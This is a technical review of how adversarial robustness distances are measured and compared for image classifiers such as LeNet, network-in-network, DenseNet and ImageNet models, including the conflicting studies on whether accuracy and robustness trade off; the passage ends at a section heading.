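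### Means, medians and robustness curves

Suppose two networks classify the same five images correctly. The first network's distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, and the second's are all 0.4. The first network has the larger mean (0.68 against 0.4), but the second has the larger median (0.4 against 0.1).

The robustness curves show where the disagreement comes from.

| Perturbation size | First network | Second network |
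|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.4 to 3.0 | 20% | 0% |
| above 3.0 | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 0.4, so the second network ranks higher on a benchmark that tests perturbations of size 0.3, and the first ranks higher on one that tests 0.5. The area under each curve equals the mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. An index based on the whole area avoids the need to choose a perturbation size but, like the mean, is sensitive to a few very robust images.

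Schott and colleagues found such a reversal in practice. At an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS kept 77%, but a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. The adversarially trained network's median adversarial perturbation is 0.34, so its accuracy falls from 88% to 50% between 0.3 and 0.34, just beyond the largest perturbation it saw in training. In ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the threshold varied.

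Schott and colleagues prefer the median because it needs no threshold and a few outliers barely affect it. They count failed attacks as infinite distances, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail. However, the median does not measure how close the nearest images are to the boundary. If two of the second network's five distances fell from 0.4 to 0.01, its median would still be 0.4.

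DeepFool's uneven accuracy affects medians too. With DeepFool alone, Schott and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 1.2 for the plain network and 9.0 for the adversarially trained one. With the best of all their attacks, the medians were 1.1 and 1.4, which reduced the adversarially trained network's apparent advantage from sevenfold to about 30%.

### What to do with misclassified images

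An image that a network misclassifies still has a distance to the decision boundary, and researchers have treated that distance in at least four ways. Suppose network A classifies ten images correctly, each at distance 0.4, while network B classifies eight correctly, each at distance 0.48, and two wrongly, each at distance 0.3.

| Treatment of misclassified images | Average for A | Average for B |
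|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Count the distance as positive | 0.4 | 0.444 |
| Count it as zero | 0.4 | 0.384 |
| Count it as negative | 0.4 | 0.324 |

B is more robust in the first two rows and A in the last two. All four conventions for handling misclassified images are in use. Bosman's group left them out. DeepFool averages over the whole test set and measures the distance to a change in the predicted label, so misclassified images count as positive distances. Schott and colleagues count them as zero. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) defines a signed distance that is negative for misclassified images, but averages its absolute values. The workshop version averages the signed distances.

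How misclassified images are counted matters a lot when testing whether more accurate networks are more robust. Assigning them a zero or negative distance builds test error into the measure, so a more accurate network gets a higher score even if its distances on correctly classified images are no larger. Excluding them avoids this, but then each network's average covers a different set of images, and the less accurate network's average probably excludes more of the difficult ones. The cleanest comparison uses only the images that both networks classify correctly.

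Giving misclassified images a distance of zero also changes what the median describes. In the DeepFool experiments, CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of ImageNet images and GoogLeNet 31.3%. If those images were counted as zeros, CaffeNet's median would be the 13th percentile of the distances on its correctly classified images, and GoogLeNet's the 27th.

### Minimum and average margin

Wu and Yu argue that ordinary training increases the smallest distance in the training set at the expense of the average. By "margin" they mean this distance, measured in the input space, not a difference between logits.

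The argument starts from a theorem by Soudry and co-workers about two classes that a hyperplane can separate. Training a linear classifier on them by gradient descent with a standard loss, such as the logistic loss, gradually turns its hyperplane toward that of the support vector machine, which has the largest possible minimum distance to the training images. The theorem doesn't cover the average distance.

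Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier, for which the distances have an exact formula, to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. The minimum distance rose toward the support vector machine's value. The average distance fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling after the training error had reached zero, and it fell on the test images too.

The geometry of a linear classifier makes it plausible that increasing the minimum distance to the boundary can reduce the average distance. If the hyperplane passes through the origin and makes no errors, the average distance is w·v/‖w‖, where v is the average image after reversing the sign of one class. The average is large when w points along v, while the minimum depends only on the images closest to the hyperplane. Turning w to move those few images away can bring most of the others closer. On a very symmetric dataset, the direction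 of w that maximises the minimum can coincide with v, and Wu and Yu say that the minimum and the average don't always conflict.

They report the same pattern for networks with one hidden layer and for convolutional networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This evidence is weaker because they had to estimate the distances much as CLEVER does, from the steepest gradient at random points within a distance of 5 from the image. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the estimated average distance was only 0.09. Most of the sampled region was therefore much farther from the image than that, and if the gradient became steeper there, the estimate would fall even if the boundary stayed where it was.

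The robust accuracies of the two MNIST convolutional networks in the table raise a further doubt. One network had ordinary training, and the other was trained with a penalty that limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The attack is projected gradient descent in ℓ2, which takes many small gradient steps.

| Perturbation size | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.3% |
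| 0.5 | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| 1.0 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 58.3% |
| 2.0 | 87.5% | 27.0% |
| Estimated average distance | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The curves cross between 0.5 and 1.0, and beyond that the network with the smaller average distance looks far more robust. But the ordinary network's curve almost stops falling after 1.0, which is more typical of an attack that has stopped working than of a robust network. Schott's plain MNIST network had only 8% accuracy at 1.5 under a wider set of attacks. The crossing here may well be an artefact of the attack.

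If Wu and Yu are right, training time also has to be comparable. In their experiments, the average distance kept shrinking after the training and test errors had levelled off, so two networks with the same test error could have different averages because one trained for longer. The minimum distance is a poor substitute for the average because it depends on a single image and, with signed distances, is negative as soon as the network makes one mistake.

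### The same architecture on different data

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tested how much the data matter when the architecture stays the same. They trained a LeNet, a ResNet-50 and a fully connected network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, 20 times each, using the same sets of random starting weights for both datasets. They also enlarged the MNIST images to 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so that every network had the same number of inputs.

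They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at ℓ∞ sizes from 0 to 0.3. Their score is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the accuracy on unperturbed images and by the width of the interval. Dividing by the unperturbed accuracy keeps a network from scoring higher just because it started with a higher accuracy. With a perfect attack, the score would be the average distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest change of label, counting distances above 0.3 as 0.3, divided by 0.3.

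For all three architectures, the MNIST networks were more robust at every stage of training the team checked, except that ResNet-50 showed no difference after the first pass.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both the images and the task. To separate the two, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. After the first pass through the data, the digit networks were more robust than the object networks for every architecture, so the task affects robustness even when the images are alike.

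The digit networks trained on blended images were less robust than those trained on plain MNIST, which the team attributes to the image distribution. Lower contrast could explain part of the difference. Blending halves the gap in brightness between a white stroke and a black background, so a perturbation of 0.1 becomes twice as large relative to the digit.

The attack is weak, as the team acknowledges, and its error could differ between the datasets. Still, the result is a good reason not to compare a LeNet's distance on MNIST with another architecture's distance on CIFAR-10.

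### Input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that networks become more vulnerable as the number of input values, d, increases. They show that at initialisation the ℓ1 norm of a network's gradients grows as √d, whatever the network's topology. An earlier argument had predicted growth proportional to d.

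A single unit with d inputs shows where the square root comes from. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of about 1/√d, which keeps the unit's output at roughly the same scale for any d. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is then about d × 1/√d = √d, while their ℓ2 norm stays roughly constant.

In ℓ∞, the first-order estimate divides the logit margin by the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so if the margins stay the same, the estimated distance shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 input, so its ℓ∞ distance would be seven times smaller. In ℓ2, the estimate would not change, but the image's norm would be about seven times as large. DeepFool's average, which divides each perturbation's norm by the image's norm, would therefore fall by a factor of about seven even if the two networks did not differ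 in quality.

A larger input doesn't have to make a network less robust, though. Suppose we double the width and height of a classifier's images by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies, and a new network averages each block before applying the old classifier. Each gradient entry becomes a quarter of its old size and appears four times, so the ℓ1 norm and the estimated ℓ∞ distance stay the same. The estimated ℓ2 distance doubles, but so does the ℓ2 norm of the image. The √d growth therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, which training can change.

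Kunhardt's experiment also shows that input dimension can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks differed in robustness even though both had 3,072 inputs. The team suggests that MNIST images vary in fewer independent ways than CIFAR-10 images.

Later work supports the trend. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases, across several image datasets and architectures. It does not determine whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

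*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the images at their full size, 3 × 224² values, but restricts the perturbation to a subspace of lower dimension. An attack restricted in this way cannot find a distance smaller than ρ(x), so any such restriction has to be the same for both networks.

### What to state with a distance

For someone else to compare a published distance with their own, the publication has to state:

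- the norm, and the pixel range in which it measures length
- the dataset, the input size, and which images it used (gradient norms differ between training and test sets, according to Simon-Gabriel's group)
- the preprocessing, and whether perturbed pixels had to stay within the valid range
- the estimate or attack, its settings, and how often it failed
- the treatment of misclassified images and failed attacks, along with the test error
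- any division by the length of the image
- how long each network trained, and whether it had adversarial training
- the robustness curve, or at least several percentiles in addition to the mean

It is better still to publish the distance, image length, true label and predicted label for every image, because readers can then compute any of these averages themselves and compare the networks only on images that both classify correctly.

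## What was measured on LeNet, network-in-network and DenseNet?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the robustness of six networks, two on each of three datasets. DenseNet isn't among them because it appeared a year later.

### DeepFool's six networks

Each distance in the table is an average of the perturbation's length divided by the image's length, with both measured in the same norm. The paper gives ℓ∞ values only for the four smaller networks.

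| Dataset | Network | Test error | Average distance, ℓ2 | Average distance, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network-in-network | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | not given |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | not given |

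The more accurate network is also more robust on MNIST, but less robust on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, LeNet makes almost twice as many errors as network-in-network, but its ℓ2 distance is 30% larger and its ℓ∞ distance is almost twice as large. On the third dataset, CaffeNet's distance is about 40% larger than GoogLeNet's.

When all six networks are pooled, however, the rank correlation between test error and ℓ2 distance is −0.89. More accurate networks therefore look much more robust, but nearly all of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets. The MNIST networks have the lowest errors and the largest distances, and the ImageNet networks have the highest errors and the smallest distances. LeNet's average distance falls from 0.20 on MNIST to 0.030 on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the experiment in which Kunhardt and colleagues trained the same architectures on both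 datasets. Only comparisons within a dataset are evidence about whether accuracy and robustness conflict.

There are only three such comparisons. If a coin toss decided which network in each pair was more robust, the less accurate network would be the more robust one in at least two of the three pairs half the time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) is a much larger test, comparing 18 ImageNet models.

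The paper also reports only one trained network of each kind, and the networks in a pair differ in depth, size and training as well as accuracy. Training alone can change the average distance by more than the gap between two architectures. Fine-tuning network-in-network on DeepFool's perturbed images raised its average distance by about 40%, to roughly 0.032, which is above the original LeNet's 0.030.

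The slower optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues ranks the networks within each pair in the same order, which supports that order, at least for these networks. It gives 0.25 for LeNet and 0.12 for the fully connected network on MNIST, and 0.024 for network-in-network and 0.039 for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method reverses DeepFool's order, giving 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet. But its perturbations are much longer than DeepFool's, so it is less trustworthy. DeepFool also has errors, which later tests found to be larger on deep networks than on a LeNet. GoogLeNet and network-in-network are the deeper networks in their pairs, so a better attack would probably shorten their distances more than those of the shallower networks and widen the gaps.

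DeepFool's averages count misclassified images as positive distances, and this choice could matter more. If these images are, on average, as far from the boundary as the others, counting them as zero would give 0.020 for network-in-network and 0.023 for LeNet, which keeps the order. Counting them as negative instead would give 0.018 and 0.016, which reverses the order, and the ImageNet pair would reverse too. Misclassified images are probably closer to the boundary than this assumes, which would weaken the effect.

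### A linear program for the distance

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) measured a LeNet and a network-in-network differently. They worried that researchers were training networks on the output of one attack and then measuring the improvement with the same attack. A network could learn to resist that attack and remain just as easy to fool with another.

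Their method measures perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm and starts by describing the network exactly as a set of constraints. Each convolutional or fully connected layer is a set of linear equations, and each ReLU is a choice between two cases, off and on. A few more linear inequalities require a chosen rival class to have the highest logit. The smallest perturbation that satisfies all these constraints is the smallest that produces that class, but there are too many possible combinations of ReLU cases to find it in practice.

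Bastani and colleagues remove the choices by fixing every ReLU in the case that holds at the original image. They treat max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of a group of values, similarly. The remaining constraints describe the region around the image where the network is linear. Minimising the largest pixel change within this region is a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers.

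Any perturbation that the linear program finds reaches the rival class, so its length is an upper bound on ρ(x). The first-order estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. In the earlier example where a unit switched at distance 0.25, the first-order estimate was 0.5, but the linear program would find no label change in that direction because the margin is still 1 at the edge of the region.

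Two shortcuts make the method faster. It considers only the class with the second-highest logit, although another class may be nearer. It also starts by solving the equations alone, then adds the inequalities that the solution violates and solves again. On LeNet, this second shortcut reduced the time for one image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

To summarise a network, the team chose a threshold ε and defined two statistics:

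- adversarial frequency, the share of images with ρ(x) at or below ε
- adversarial severity, the average ρ(x) of those images, where a smaller number is worse

ε was 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.078 on the 0–1 scale. The linear program never underestimates ρ(x), so it can underestimate the frequency but not overestimate it. Its estimate of the severity can be wrong in either direction.

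Severity can also get worse when a network improves. Suppose five images have distances of 5, 10, 30, 40 and 50. The frequency is 40% and the severity is 7.5. If training moves the second image from 10 to 25, the frequency falls to 20%, but the severity worsens to 5 even though no image has moved closer to the boundary. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, and use severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

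### LeNet and overfitting to one attack

The team tested a LeNet with ReLUs on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and used the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues as a baseline. They then fine-tuned the network with each method. In each round they computed a perturbation for every training image, added the perturbed images to the training set and continued training at a lower learning rate.

| LeNet | Accuracy | Frequency, optimiser | Frequency, linear program | Severity, optimiser | Severity, linear program |
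|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Optimiser, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Optimiser, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Linear program, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Linear program, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, the linear program found label changes within the threshold for 715 images, the optimiser for 132, and the fast gradient sign method, with a step of 20, for one image. Using only the fast gradient sign method would make this LeNet seem almost perfectly robust at this threshold, although at least 7% of its labels can change.

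Part of the gap between the optimiser and the linear program may come from how the team counted successes. MNIST pixels are whole numbers, and rounding a perturbed image can restore the original label, so the team accepted a perturbation from the optimiser only if the new class's logit led by at least 0.15. They describe a similar requirement for the linear program only during fine-tuning.

Two rounds of fine-tuning with the optimiser reduced the number of images on which the optimiser could fool the network from 132 to 99. The linear program's count fell only from 715 to 697. The network had mostly learned to resist the kind of perturbations used in training. Fine-tuning with the linear program reduced both counts, to 503 for the linear program and 112 for the optimiser.

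Each method therefore ranks the network it helped to train as more robust. The optimiser's ranking is based on only 13 images and could easily be due to chance, while the linear program's is based on 194. The linear program is also the stronger test here because it finds many more label changes. But one of the networks was trained on its output, so a third strong attack would have given a fairer comparison.

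### Network-in-network on CIFAR-10

Bastani and colleagues also applied the linear program to a 23-layer network-in-network that classified 91.31% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds. The frequency was 61.5% and the severity was 2.82, or about 0.011 on the 0–1 scale.

After one round of fine-tuning, the frequency was 59.6%, the severity was 3.88 and the accuracy was 90.35%. The team describe this as a slight improvement and conclude that networks like this one need new techniques. However, the frequency understates the change. Among images on which the program could fool the network, the average distance rose by 38%, from 2.8 to 3.9, but a typical image still counts towards the frequency because both distances are far below the threshold of 20. The team's plot shows most of the improvement at small perturbation sizes.

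The true frequency was probably much higher than 61.5%. If the remaining 38.5% of images had distances above 0.078, the average over all images would be at least 0.030. DeepFool's ℓ∞ average for its network-in-network was 0.008 of the largest pixel value. Differences in training between the two teams' networks seem unlikely to explain a factor of nearly four. More likely, for many images, the linear program missed a label change just outside the linear region it searched. If so, the small drop in frequency after fine-tuning could partly reflect a change in the size of the linear regions.

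It is tempting to compare this 61.5% with LeNet's 7.15%, as Bastani and colleagues do when they contrast the two networks. But LeNet was classifying digits and network-in-network was classifying photographs. DeepFool's ℓ∞ averages allow a rough separation of the two effects. The distance falls by a factor of 12.5 from LeNet on MNIST to network-in-network on CIFAR-10. Moving LeNet to CIFAR-10 accounts for a factor of 6.7, and replacing it with network-in-network accounts for the other 1.9. (The two LeNets were not identical, since the CIFAR-10 version had an extra layer.)

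### LeNet, network-in-network and DenseNet in one study

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, tested all three architectures and four others on CIFAR-10. Their attacks use only a network's outputs, not first-order or second-order estimates. They search for a label change with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate perturbations and favours the better ones. One attack changes at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels by any amount, and the other changes every pixel by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 levels out of 255.

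The result for each network is the share of attacks that succeed at each limit, which gives a few points on a curve rather than a distance for each image. Because the attacks don't use gradients, gradient masking can't hinder them in the usual way. But an evolutionary search through 3,072 pixel values can easily miss a perturbation that would change the label.

The preliminary tests in the preprint *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) show how much the search algorithm matters. They cover a ResNet and a CapsNet, which groups its units into "capsules", on 100 random images. The table gives the success rates when each pixel could change by at most 10 levels.

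| Search algorithm | ResNet | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 82% | 23% |
| CMA-ES | 83% | 97% |

CapsNet looks far more robust than ResNet under differential evolution, but less robust under CMA-ES, which adapts the distribution from which it draws candidates. The researchers chose CMA-ES for the main comparison because it did better in every ℓ∞ test. The reversal is a good reason to be cautious about rankings from any single black-box search, including rankings of LeNet, network-in-network and DenseNet.

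A success rate is even less informative for DeepFool, which keeps perturbing the input until the label changes. *Testing the limits* applies DeepFool and other attacks to a LeNet and four other networks, and reports accuracy and misclassification rates. Without a limit on perturbation size, a high misclassification rate under DeepFool mainly shows that the algorithm finished, so robustness has to be judged from the length of the perturbation.

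### DenseNet and the influence measure

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compared a DenseNet121 with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Their influence measure considers an infinitesimally small perturbation and compares two effects, the change in a loss and the change in all the predicted probabilities. It is the largest possible ratio of the squared change in the loss to the squared size of the change in the probabilities:

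FI = gᵀ F⁺ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss, F is the Fisher information matrix, and F⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts F only in the directions where the probabilities change. Shu and Zhu used the loss for the predicted class when they compared training and test images.

This looks like a measure of sensitivity to the input, but the input gradient cancels out. Take two classes with a logit margin z, and let p be the predicted class's probability. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇z, and the Fisher matrix has the single nonzero eigenvalue p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², in the direction of ∇z. Therefore

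FI = (1 − p)²‖∇z‖² / (p(1 − p)‖∇z‖²) = (1 − p)/p

The same result holds for ten classes if the nine differences between the logits' gradients are linearly independent, as nine vectors with 3,072 entries each almost always are. The influence measure and the network's confidence can then each be calculated from the other. The table gives Shu and Zhu's values on the test images, with the confidence that each value implies in brackets.

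| Percentile of influence | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.031 (97.0%) | 0.0018 (99.8%) |
| 90th | 0.343 (74.5%) | 0.097 (91.2%) |
| 95th | 0.678 (59.6%) | 0.352 (74.0%) |
| 99th | 1.215 (45.1%) | 0.951 (51.3%) |
| Largest | 3.579 (21.8%) | 2.215 (31.1%) |

DenseNet121's values are lower throughout, and it was more accurate, at 91.16% against 88.70%. Shu and Zhu conclude that it is preferable for both sensitivity and accuracy. The formula supports a narrower conclusion, that DenseNet121 was more confident. Like the largest eigenvalue of F, FI changes when all the logits are rescaled, even though rescaling doesn't move the decision boundary.

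This reading fits their observation that perturbing the networks' weights instead of the pixels gave a very similar pattern of values. The formula predicts this similarity because it contains only p, not the pixels or the weights.

In the more recent Fisher information study by Zhang and colleagues, DenseNet121 was instead the least robust of the four networks. Neither result gives the distance from an image to DenseNet121's decision boundary, so their disagreement isn't evidence for or against a large ρ(x).

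*Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) evaluates LeNet and DenseNet with another metric and compares it with accuracy under two attacks. A normally trained LeNet scored 93.8 on MNIST, and its accuracy was 2.82% and 1.01% under the attacks. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on its gradients scored only 77.9 but kept accuracies of 18.6% and 17.2%. The paper reports that the metric agrees well with attack results on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, but these two examples show that scores can't be compared across the two datasets.

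### How common are the nearby label changes?

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object to the minimal perturbation itself as a measure because it gives little information about how common label-changing perturbations are. They propose measuring the probability that a random perturbation up to a stated size changes the label. If ρ(x) is larger than that size, the probability is zero. Otherwise, two networks with the same ρ(x) might have probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion.

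Plain sampling would need billions of trials to detect the rarer event, so the team use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw many random perturbations and record how close each one comes to changing the label.
2. Keep a fixed fraction of them, say the closest tenth.
3. Copy these until the sample is back to its original size, then move each copy at random without letting it fall below the level just reached.
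4. Repeat until the level reaches the decision boundary.

If this takes six rounds that each keep a tenth, the probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

For LeNet, the random-subspace experiment of Fawzi and colleagues gives some idea of how rare short label-changing perturbations are. When perturbations were restricted to a random subspace with a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the shortest one that changed the label was on average about 10.5 times as long as the unrestricted one on MNIST and 11 times as long on CIFAR-10. Multiplying these ratios by DeepFool's averages gives a perturbation roughly twice as long as the image on MNIST and about a third as long on CIFAR-10. This estimate is crude because the averages may come from different trained LeNets.

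## Do networks with lower test error have smaller or larger distances?

DeepFool's three pairs of networks are too few to answer this question, and two larger studies of ImageNet networks reached opposite conclusions. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found that changing a more accurate network's label takes a larger perturbation. Su, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that it takes a smaller one.

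### Eight networks and eighteen

Rozsa and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, two versions of GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Their attacks choose one direction and look for the smallest step along it that changes the label. The team used three directions:

- the sign of the loss gradient
- the loss gradient itself
- a "hot/cold" direction, which lowers the correct class's score and raises that of the most similar class

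The average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths of the perturbations generally rose as test error fell. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the step along the loss gradient had an ℓ2 length of 15.8 on VGG-16, 60.9 on a GoogLeNet, 111.4 on ResNet-50 and 165.9 on ResNet-152, with pixels on the 0–255 scale. The team attributes this trend to more accurate networks learning features that separate the classes better, which helps with both accuracy and robustness.

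Su and colleagues tested 18 networks from seven families, including three DenseNets. They used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method for ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2, and adjusted each attack by binary search to get short perturbations.

| | Rozsa and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the networks | 25.1% to 43.2% | 17.3% to 58.5% |
| Images | 10,000 training images that all eight networks classify correctly | 1,000 validation images, minus those the network misclassifies |
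| Attacks | one fixed direction per image | many steps, with a new gradient each time |
| New label in the main results | any wrong class | one random wrong class |
| Distance of more accurate networks | larger | smaller |

Su's team summarised their result as a law. For six of the networks, they fitted

ℓ∞ distance = 0.062 + 0.029 ln(test error)

where the test error is a fraction, so 43.1% is 0.431. Halving the error lowers the distance by 0.029 ln 2, or about 0.02. The formula gives these distances for the six networks:

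| Network | Test error | ℓ∞ distance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.1% | 0.038 |
| VGG 19 | 28.9% | 0.026 |
| VGG 16 | 28.5% | 0.026 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 22.2% | 0.018 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.6% | 0.015 |
| NASNet | 17.3% | 0.011 |

The law can't hold for much more accurate networks, because the formula reaches zero at a test error of about 12%.

Su and colleagues also concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does, since networks of the same family had similar distances despite different depths and parameter counts. In the table, AlexNet's distance is about two and a half times that of Inception-ResNet-v2, although the two networks are similar in size, with about 60 million and 56 million parameters.

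### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of images probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Su's team repeated their experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend was much the same. The choice of networks isn't enough to explain it either, because both studies include VGG-16 and a 152-layer ResNet (in slightly different versions) and rank them in opposite orders.

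Input size could explain a little of the trend that Su's team found. NASNet takes images of 331 by 331 pixels and AlexNet takes 227 by 227, so NASNet has about 2.1 times as many inputs. If ℓ∞ distances shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, input size alone would make NASNet's about 1.5 times smaller, but the formula's distances for the two networks differ by a factor of 3.4. In ℓ2, the team divided each distance by the number of pixels. Dividing by the square root would have given the typical change per pixel, so this makes networks with large inputs look less robust than they are.

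A bigger problem is that the team fitted only the six networks on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Along this frontier, distance has to fall as accuracy rises, because otherwise one network would be both more accurate and more robust than another. The selection therefore guarantees the downward slope, and only its size and shape are findings. The other 12 networks lie below the frontier, and some are neither accurate nor robust. MobileNet-0.50-160, for instance, has a test error of 40.9% and was among the most vulnerable in the study.

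Within a family, by contrast, lower test error tends to go with slightly larger distances. The deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were a little more robust in ℓ∞ than the shallower ones, and deeper networks in these families are generally more accurate. Three of the eight networks in the study by Rozsa and colleagues are ResNets, so this effect may explain part of their result.

The two studies also measured different distances. Su's fitted formulas use attacks that aim for a random wrong class, which is usually much farther away than the nearest one, whose distance is ρ(x). For example, network A's nearest wrong class might be 0.1 away and its average wrong class 1.0 away, while network B's are 0.2 and 0.6 away. A is more robust against attacks with random targets, but B has the larger ρ(x). Su's team suggests that a network which distinguishes dog breeds more finely may be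 more accurate but easier to push from one breed to another. This would reduce ρ(x) but might have little effect on the distance to a random class.

Rozsa's attacks are indeed designed to find any label change, but they are weak because they follow a single direction from the original image. Their perturbations can therefore be much longer than necessary, and the excess can differ between networks. On ImageNet, for example, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool ranked CaffeNet and GoogLeNet in opposite orders. If single-direction attacks overestimate the distance more on deeper networks, they would produce the trend Rozsa's team found even with equal true distances.

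The study by Su and colleagues is therefore the better evidence on how the older ImageNet architectures compare, but weaker evidence for a general law. The direct test would be to run a modern untargeted minimum-norm attack on all of these networks and correlate the distances with test error.

Su's team also found that an attack's success rate can rank networks' robustness incorrectly. When they required the target class's logit to lead by 40, the Carlini–Wagner attack almost always failed on MobileNet-0.50-160, one of the networks with the shortest distances. Logit ranges differ between networks, so a lead of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others.

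### Error on noisy images

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) shows that distance is much more closely related to the error rate on noisy copies of an image than to test error on unperturbed images, so the latter may be the wrong quantity to compare with distance.

For a linear classifier the relation is exact. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image at ℓ2 distance d from the decision boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The label changes when that number exceeds d in the direction of the boundary, which happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

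d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then d is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. A network that classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly can therefore have an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

Reducing the error in noise increases the distance surprisingly slowly:

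| Error at σ = 0.1 | Distance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gives a 1% error rate and compared it with the shortest perturbation found by projected gradient descent. Most points lay close to the line the formula predicts for a linear classifier. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with distances larger than predicted.

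The formula works less well for individual images with many possible labels, because the error rate for one class is a poor guide to how close another class is. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack changed the label to "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

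A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for any classifier, linear or not. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, and the distances for the five networks the team tested were already close to it. The theorem concerns noisy images, though, so it doesn't limit ρ(x) at the original image.

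Two networks with the same test error on unperturbed images can have very different error rates on noisy images, and the formula would then predict different distances for them. Even after Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, its accuracy was only 77.5% on noisy test images, compared with 99.9% on noisy training images.

Measuring error in noise takes no gradients, so it is also a useful check for gradient masking. The team tested several published defences that only hid the network's gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a real improvement in robustness can also fail this check. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise, and the team attribute this to its boundary being far from linear.

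### Predicting test accuracy from distances

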